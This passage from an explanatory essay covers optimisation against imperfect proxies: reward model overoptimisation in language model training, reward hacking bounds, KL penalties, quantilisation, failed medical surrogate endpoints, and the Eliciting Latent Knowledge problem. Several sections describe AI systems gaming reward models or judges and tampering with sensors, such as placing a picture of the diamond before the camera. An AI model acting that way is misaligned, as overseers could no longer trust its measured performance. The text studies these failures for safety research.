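The second row follows from Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors. In the third row, the error inflates the scores of the best cases, so they are easy to find by selecting high scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example therefore proves that selection can drive a target to its minimum, but not that heavy-tailed errors usually have this effect.

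The coupling also explains why, in their result, the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is odd because a lighter tail is usually an advantage when errors are independent. If the overall probability of an error above x is 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x², the average target at a high threshold m is about 1/m⁴. Errors of a given size are rarer with a lighter tail, and under this coupling they occur only with even smaller targets.

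Someone who knows how the errors are distributed, but not how they relate to the target, can't predict what strict selection will do. Measuring the target in a few high-scoring cases would help more than measuring it in a random sample, because a random sample contains hardly any extreme scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several proxies. If the school averaged two exams with independent errors, the understanding of the top scorer out of 1,000 would average 2.6 instead of 2.3. The median of three exams would be safer than the average against the clerk's slips, because a single slip can't push the median above all the correct marks. But neither method removes an error that the exams share, such as a reward for reading quickly.

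## Training a system against a learned proxy

A school that gives a prize for the highest mark chooses among exam papers that students have already written. A student who instead practises for months with an automatic marking program, keeping every change of style that raises the score, may end up writing answers unlike any that the program's designers tested it on. The program's accuracy on ordinary answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on these.

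Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model to give responses that people prefer. Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict them. The process has three stages:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. The reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, people prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
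3. The language model, or *policy*, writes new responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, and this stage repeats over and over.

The reward model's score is the proxy, and the response's actual quality is the target. Developers can also use the score without changing the policy. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n responses to each prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

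Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every text some probability, however small. Strictly speaking, then, training doesn't make any new response possible. But best-of-1,000 will practically never find a response that the policy would write once in 10³⁰ attempts. Training can make that response common, because each adjustment starts from the policy that the last one produced.

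### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out something people value. In its model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot keeps changing the world to increase a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

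| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile because revenue and engagement are so low that the system can raise them a lot by giving up a little diversity and well-being. After the halfway point, the losses outweigh the gains, but the proxy keeps rising.

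Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The minimum might still be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is arbitrarily bad. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and gains in other attributes must not be able to make up for an unlimited fall in any one attribute. The second condition would fail if, for example, revenue and well-being had to add up to at most 10 and people valued their sum. Each unit of lost well-being would then allow one more unit of revenue, and the total would stay at 10.

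The theorems describe the eventual result of optimising a proxy without limit, but they don't establish how soon the harm starts. They also assume that the omitted attributes have no effect on the proxy. A reward model, however, takes the whole response as input, so its score may partly reflect everything people care about.

Two remedies work in the model. The first is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that gains in the proxy are real gains, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time.

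### An experiment with an artificial gold standard

Nobody can observe directly how good a policy's responses are, and asking people to judge enough of them to plot a curve would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

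They measured optimisation by the KL divergence of the final policy from the initial one, in *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For best-of-n there is a formula, in which log means the natural logarithm:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a share u of the policy's possible responses score lower than a given response, choosing the best of n multiplies that response's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor. It gives 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000. If responses can tie, the formula gives an upper limit. For example, a policy that always writes the same response doesn't change under best-of-n.

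With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, measured from the initial policy's average:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

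The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies.

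Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall in the gold score, because they would make it rise steadily with the proxy score, as understanding rose with exam marks. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it stops helping.

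The experiment's main weakness is its artificial gold standard. The gold model and its proxies are networks of the same type, so they may share errors that people would notice. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, since they always favoured the response with the higher gold score. Most importantly, the experiment can't detect any difference between what the gold model rewards and what people want, so a policy could score well with both models and still be bad.

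The reinforcement learning curve also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model during training. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from the updates is the extra term, βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The researchers did not test either assumption.

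### Does the true score always rise and then fall?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) asked what shapes the curve can take when a developer uses best-of-n or similar methods. Suppose a response's quality equals its reward-model rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to 0.95, and then falls steadily to 0 for the highest-scoring response. Average quality rises from 0.48 with no selection to 0.72 with best-of-6, but falls to 0.19 with best-of-100 and 0.02 with best-of-1,000. The reward model ranks the lower 95% of responses correctly, but strong selection picks almost entirely from the top 5%, where higher scores mean lower quality.

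As a system is trained harder against an imperfect proxy, true quality may keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on whether quality rises or falls with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring responses and among the highest-scoring ones.

The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it cannot, whatever the relation between score and quality. Suppose that only responses scoring between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.999th are good. The chance of getting a good response is then 9% with no selection, 71% with best-of-25, 1% with best-of-1,000 and nearly 100% with best-of-a-million, so the curve turns twice. The curve does have a single peak if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which may be the common case.

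Their remedy is either to find the peak and stop there, or to choose randomly among the n responses, with higher odds for higher scores. In their tests, small reward models learned from the judgements of a larger one, and in some runs any optimisation made the responses worse. The method could find the best setting in each case, but it needs true scores for a sample of responses, so a developer without a trusted source of those scores can't locate the peak.

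### Newer models and other kinds of training

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-standard design with much newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached.

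They also derived a limit on the possible gain. If the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and K is the KL divergence in nats, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part limits how far any policy can improve by moving a given distance. For best-of-1,000 it gives 3.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.24 that the best of 1,000 students would average. The other part reflects what the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a developer who knew which of these was best still couldn't do better than choose it. If every response is relevant, 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises this part of the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

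The measured peaks grew at about this slow rate. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. So the experiment is good evidence that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The theory also explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. Like Khalaf and colleagues, the researchers tested only selection and similar reweighting of existing responses, so neither study shows how far reinforcement learning would push a recent model.

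The problem also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. Both the curve d(α − β log d) and a quadratic in d, the form that fitted best-of-n, fitted the results well. Correcting for response length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse.

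Developers can also optimise a proxy without training the policy, by rewriting its instructions. Wahi describes a defect-finding system whose explanations were judged by another model. One change to the instructions made the system use wording that the judge was more likely to pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

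### A penalty for moving away from the initial policy

Most developers try to limit the damage by subtracting a penalty, so that training maximises

average proxy score − w × KL divergence from the initial policy

where the weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model learned. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. For a given KL divergence, policies trained with it had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the details of the training.

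Kwa and colleagues' theorems on selection showed how much the tail of the error matters, and they prove a similar result for this penalty. If target and error are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, the average target rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker. For example, if both follow a standard normal distribution, the best policy under the penalty raises each by 1/w on average. With w = 0.5, the proxy rises by 4 on average, and half of that increase comes from the target.

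If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. Under the initial policy, an error above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could produce such errors once in 10,000 responses and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. The average target value would hardly change, because so few responses differ, unless the target was heavy-tailed too. If the proxy score instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

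This theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A policy could also raise its proxy score by improving its responses, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Capping the reward model's scores would rule out these extreme cases.

The researchers examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. On random strings of text, the larger model's scores were harder to classify, but the smaller model's again looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for texts that would get extreme scores from the larger model. The best one scored only about 2 points above average and was extremely improbable. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would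 use about 13 nats to raise its average score by 0.02.

These results are reassuring about very large errors in those two models. But they describe only the scores. Measuring the errors would require knowing the true quality, and a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent of the target. If they were independent and light-tailed, the best policy under a weaker penalty would always have a higher average target, so the falls that Gao and colleagues observed probably come from errors that depend on the target. A KL penalty can slow such a fall, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will prevent one.

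### Correlation under a reference policy

A bad result from optimising a proxy isn't always the proxy's failure in an interesting sense. If somebody rewards a system for the opposite of what they want, the outcome will be bad, but the reward was never a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore define *reward hacking* in two parts:

- The proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour.
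- A policy that optimises the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

In one example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The cars' designers want short journey times but reward high average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But the definition of a proxy allows them to differ by any amount in situations that ordinary driving rarely or never produces, and optimisation may lead to those situations.

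The definition also leads to a guarantee. It uses the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the reference policy, where the ratio is how many times as often the new policy produces a given situation and action. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the proxy. If the new policy's average proxy reward is P, its average remainder can't be lower than −√(χ² − P²), so

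true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

With r = 0.8 and P = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.2 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 5, it could fall by 0.4.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive this version of the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and train policies to maximise its right-hand side. In effect, this trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar but slightly simpler method, which subtracts √(1 − r²) × √χ² from the proxy reward.

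The chi-squared divergence handles heavy tails much better than KL divergence. When the policy in the earlier example raises the probability of a huge error from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴, the KL divergence is about 0.003 nats, but χ² is about 10 billion. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the policies reach each situation, as well as how they act there. A small difference in steering can take a car somewhere the reference policy never goes. In their tests on traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose and language models, this kind of penalty prevented reward hacking while still improving on the reference policy.

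The bound is conservative because it must hold for every possible relation between proxy and target with a given correlation, including ones that are much worse than independent errors. Best-of-1,000 has a χ² of about 500, so if scores follow a bell curve, the bound guarantees an improvement only when r is above about 0.99. The school's exam had a correlation of only 0.71 with understanding, but choosing the top student out of 1,000 still worked well.

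Developers also rarely know r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 in the traffic simulation to 0.9 for blood glucose. But the worst case itself depends on the assumed r, so this doesn't reveal the true correlation. Their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' method sometimes let policies reach situations that never occurred under the reference policy, because the network that estimated the ratios had too little training. The correlation gives no information about the true reward in those situations.

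### Choosing at random from the top

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation more simply. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives and credit it to Taylor (2016). A *quantiliser* ranks a reference policy's actions by the proxy, then picks at random from the top fraction q (for example, the top 1%) rather than always taking the best. It weights each action by how often the reference policy would take it.

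No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the reference policy. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

average cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference policy

If the reference policy does something disastrous once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 1% does so at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the proxy gives disasters the highest scores, and it doesn't require knowing how the proxy's errors are distributed or what they depend on. Among all policies that never make an action more than 1/q times as probable as the reference policy does, the quantiliser also gets the highest average proxy score.

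Best-of-n has a similar bound, because it makes no response more than n times as probable. If scores follow a bell curve, responses drawn from the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5, so the two methods achieve similar scores for the same limit on harm.

If the reference policy is already risky, a bound of 100 times its average harm may be unacceptable. The guarantee also limits harm without ensuring any benefit, since the highest-scoring 1% of actions may be no better than the rest. The factors multiply when a system makes many decisions in a row. A quantiliser with q = 10% that makes ten separate choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Ranking whole sequences instead keeps the factor at 10, but the reference policy must produce sequences that are good throughout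 often enough for the quantiliser to find them.

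## Changing the proxy without changing the hidden state

People can change a proxy directly without affecting its target. For example, holding a thermometer in a warm hand can make it read 33°C, which would normally be good evidence that the room is very hot, but the room stays at 20°C.

A causal graph shows why warming a thermometer's mercury by hand changes the reading but not the room's temperature. In the graph, one arrow runs from the room's temperature to the mercury's temperature, and another from the mercury's temperature to the reading. Intervening on a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it and leaves the rest in place. Warming the mercury by hand therefore cuts the arrow from the room to the mercury. The reading still depends on the mercury, so it rises. No arrow leads from the mercury back to the room, so the room's temperature doesn't change.

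The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(S) when somebody sets a signal instead of observing it. For a fuel gauge that is right nine times in ten, in a car whose tank is equally likely to be full or empty,

P(tank full | needle points to "full") = 0.9

P(tank full | do(needle points to "full")) = 0.5

Someone who bends a fuel gauge's needle learns nothing about the fuel from its new position. Setting a signal changes the hidden state only if there is a causal path from the signal to the state. There is one from a thermostat's dial to the later temperature, but not from one geyser to the other.

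Robert Lucas made the same point about economic policy in 1976, in what economists now call the *Lucas critique*. Unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point of inflation above what people expect. If they expect 2% and get 6%, unemployment falls by 2 points. But if the government keeps inflation at 6%, people come to expect it and allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment returns to its earlier level. The correlation depended on how people behaved under the old policy.

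### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when people change a proxy, because researchers can give a drug to randomly chosen patients and see whether the target changes too. A *surrogate endpoint* is a proxy that a trial measures in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as tumour size in place of survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

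The best-known failure involved heart attack survivors, many of whom have extra, premature heartbeats. Earlier studies had found that survivors with more frequent or more severe irregular beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would also prevent sudden deaths. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking two of these drugs, encainide or flecainide, for various heart rhythm problems.

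The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It had four steps:

1. Researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms.
2. They looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's irregular beats, as measured by a portable heart monitor. The choices were encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine.
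3. They randomly assigned the patients whose beats had responded to either the active drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.
4. They counted the deaths.

According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had started the second step by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 of them (75%) had gone on to the third. The comparison therefore included only patients in whom a drug had already improved the surrogate.

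In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
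|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching individual patients would have had little warning. The trial didn't show how the drugs caused the extra deaths, but Maloney mentions that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make such a rhythm more likely when the heart's blood supply fails.

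*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a second trial, in which the researchers continued with moricizine. They also stopped this trial, after extra cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment. Beta blockers had improved survival after heart attacks, but Maloney notes that this was apparently not because they suppressed premature beats. Anyone who judged drugs by premature beats alone would therefore have approved two that killed patients and could have overlooked the survival benefit of beta blockers.

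### Two drugs that lower blood sugar

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a less clear-cut case. American and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022). In 2007 an analysis of 42 trials found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%), and another analysis found about twice the risk of heart failure. Both results appear in *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this family of drugs.

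A larger trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. Those on rosiglitazone were about as likely as those on standard drugs to be hospitalised for or die from heart or circulatory disease (a ratio of 0.99). *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* describes the result for heart attacks alone as inconclusive because so few occurred. European regulators took the drug off the market in 2010. American regulators restricted it, but lifted the restrictions in 2013 because the data had not shown a higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs (FDA, 2015). The evidence shows that rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar without the hoped-for benefit to the heart, and that it increased heart failure, but it does not show that the drug caused heart attacks.

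Jardiance, another diabetes drug, also won approval because it lowered blood sugar. Two years later, further results showed that it reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease, as Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) describe in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Both drugs lowered the same surrogate, blood sugar, so doctors could not have used it alone to tell which one would protect the heart.

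These are individual cases, and people tend to remember the failures. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) looked for a general pattern in trials published by six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. Treatment effects were 46% larger in trials with surrogate outcomes than in trials with final outcomes (confidence interval 5% to 104%). An odds ratio of 1.2 in favour of a treatment in trials with final outcomes would typically correspond to about 1.75 in trials with surrogate outcomes. But the two groups of trials tested different treatments, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any one drug's effect on a surrogate carries over to patients' health.

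### How a drug can improve the surrogate and harm the patient

Statisticians call the most dangerous case the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome.

Suppose that a drug raises a blood marker by one unit, and that each extra unit of the marker lengthens life by 0.5 years. The drug also damages the heart, which shortens life by 0.8 years. In the causal graph, one path runs from the drug to the marker to survival, and another runs from the drug straight to survival. The total effect is the sum of the two:

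(1 × 0.5) − 0.8 = −0.3 years

A trial that measured only the marker would count this drug as a success.

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list two other ways for the paradox to arise. A hidden factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or the drug may improve the surrogate in some patients while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. An example in Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, combines the two. It uses invented figures for a heart rhythm drug that affects survival only through the surrogate:

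| Patients | Share of all patients | Regular heartbeat without the drug | Regular heartbeat with the drug | Survival if irregular | Survival if regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Frail | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |

The drug gives nearly all the robust patients a regular heartbeat, but they hardly need one. It makes the heartbeat irregular in some of the frail patients, who die without a regular one. Overall, the share of patients with a regular heartbeat rises by 62 percentage points, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. The paradox is dangerous because doctors can't tell robust patients from frail ones. If they could, they could give the drug only to the robust.

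### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to check a surrogate using a trial that measures both the surrogate and the final outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about their outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Among patients with the same surrogate level, the outcome should not depend on treatment. The drug that damages the heart fails this test if no other factor is involved, because treated patients die 0.8 years sooner than untreated patients with the same marker level.

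A hidden factor can conceal the drug's damage. Suppose the body makes more of the marker when the disease is worse, so that each unit of severity raises the marker by one unit and also shortens life by 0.8 years. Nothing except severity and the drug affects the marker. If a treated and an untreated patient have the same marker level, the untreated patient must be sicker by one unit, because the drug raised only the treated patient's marker. The extra severity shortens the untreated patient's life by 0.8 years, and the drug's damage shortens the treated patient's life by the same amount. Their life expectancies are therefore equal and the marker meets Prentice's criterion exactly, even though the drug shortens every patient's life by 0.3 years overall.

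The test goes wrong because it compares patients who happen to have the same marker level. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* credits Pearl with the point that this is not the same as controlling the marker by experiment. In this example, a statistician would at least notice that patients with higher marker levels die sooner, but a doctor who knew only that the marker itself lengthens life would recommend the drug.

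*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- With or without the treatment, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and not just its average.
- At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

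Prentice's criterion guarantees only the last of these. Hsiao and colleagues also point out that researchers can check any such condition only in a trial that measured the final outcome, while surrogates are used to avoid measuring it in the next trial. The old result protects patients in the new trial only if the surrogate and the outcome are related in exactly the same way in both trials, and a new drug may have side effects that the old one didn't. Hsiao and colleagues therefore estimate how much the relation could change before an apparent benefit might turn into harm.

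A surrogate can be right on average and still be wrong about many individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case that meets Prentice's criterion exactly. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the share of patients with a good outcome rises by 3 percentage points. Yet 23.5% of patients have a bad outcome with the treatment and would have had a good one without it.

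### Comparing whole trials

*Trial-level validation* uses many trials instead of one to compare treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the final outcome. Researchers calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the final outcome that effects on the surrogate account for. Because each treatment's effect on the final outcome includes the results of its side effects, R² directly measures how well a change in the surrogate predicts a change in the final outcome.

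A proxy that predicts how individual patients fare can still be a poor guide to how much a treatment helps them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials in which 11,955 patients with breast cancer took drugs before surgery. Some had a complete response, meaning that no cancer remained in the tissue removed. These patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the complete response rate accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

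Patients with milder cancers may be more likely both to respond and to stay well, whatever treatment they get. Doctors may also react to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients who didn't respond. A drug with a low response rate can then have the same survival as one with a higher response rate.

Time without recurrence was a much better surrogate for survival in another type of breast cancer treatment. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, R² was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Using this surrogate could halve the length of a trial, since 20% of these patients relapse or die within about 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for 20% to die.

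The threshold for R² is partly a matter of judgement. A German health institute counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. For time without recurrence, the lower end is about 0.82, so even this successful surrogate would fall into the institute's middle category.

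A good result can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between effects on tumour progression and effects on survival in ten early trials, but in a later analysis of 22 trials it was 0.46. They suggest that patients whose tumours had progressed had more effective treatments available by then, which would weaken the link between progression and death.

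Blood pressure has proved more reliable than most surrogates. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, as Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints*. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore need to show only that their drugs lower it. Blood pressure differs from premature heartbeats, which also predicted deaths, because researchers had lowered it and found that heart attacks and strokes became less common.

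Ellenberg still warns that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another with a different mechanism. Yin and colleagues mention a study that linked calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, to *more* heart attacks. The study was observational, and doctors may have prescribed these drugs to patients already at higher risk, so it is weak evidence against blood pressure as a surrogate. But it is a good reason to keep measuring heart attacks after a drug has been approved for lowering blood pressure.

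### Predictors trained on sensor readings

An AI system that learns to predict sensor readings faces a similar problem, because an action can change the readings without changing what they are supposed to show. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* learns what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. An AI system uses the predictor to choose actions after which the camera will show the diamond in its place. Keeping thieves out would achieve this, but so would putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

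The predictor may represent what really happens to the diamond, just as the small transformers represented hidden states they never observed. The problem is to extract this *latent knowledge*. An obvious method is to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for training in cases they can judge. Two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the camera.

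| Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | An empty stand | No | No |
| Stolen | A picture of the diamond | No | Yes |

If all the training cases match the first two rows, they can't favour one reporter over the other. The developers could stage some thefts with pictures and label them correctly, but a reporter could then learn to simulate a person who knows about pictures. That reporter would still be wrong about any trick this person would miss. Favouring simpler reporters doesn't reliably help either. If the predictor represents the world very differently from the way people do, translating its representation could be more complicated than simulating a person.

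Later work has made progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2022 Collin Burns and three co-authors searched a language model's activations for latent knowledge without using any correct answers. They looked for a feature that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial, as truth does. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can also meet this requirement. In some of their experiments, the method found the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

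*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, is closer to the vault example. The researchers built four text datasets in which a model predicts several measurements of an outcome. The task is to distinguish cases where the outcome really occurred from cases where tampering made every measurement look good. The training data included some examples known to be free of tampering. The researchers' methods beat simple alternatives on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

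The most encouraging figures come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations for prompts without Bob, and tested them on prompts with Bob. On prompts with Bob, the models' own outputs were worse at separating true answers from false ones. The best classifier recovered 89% of this loss, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

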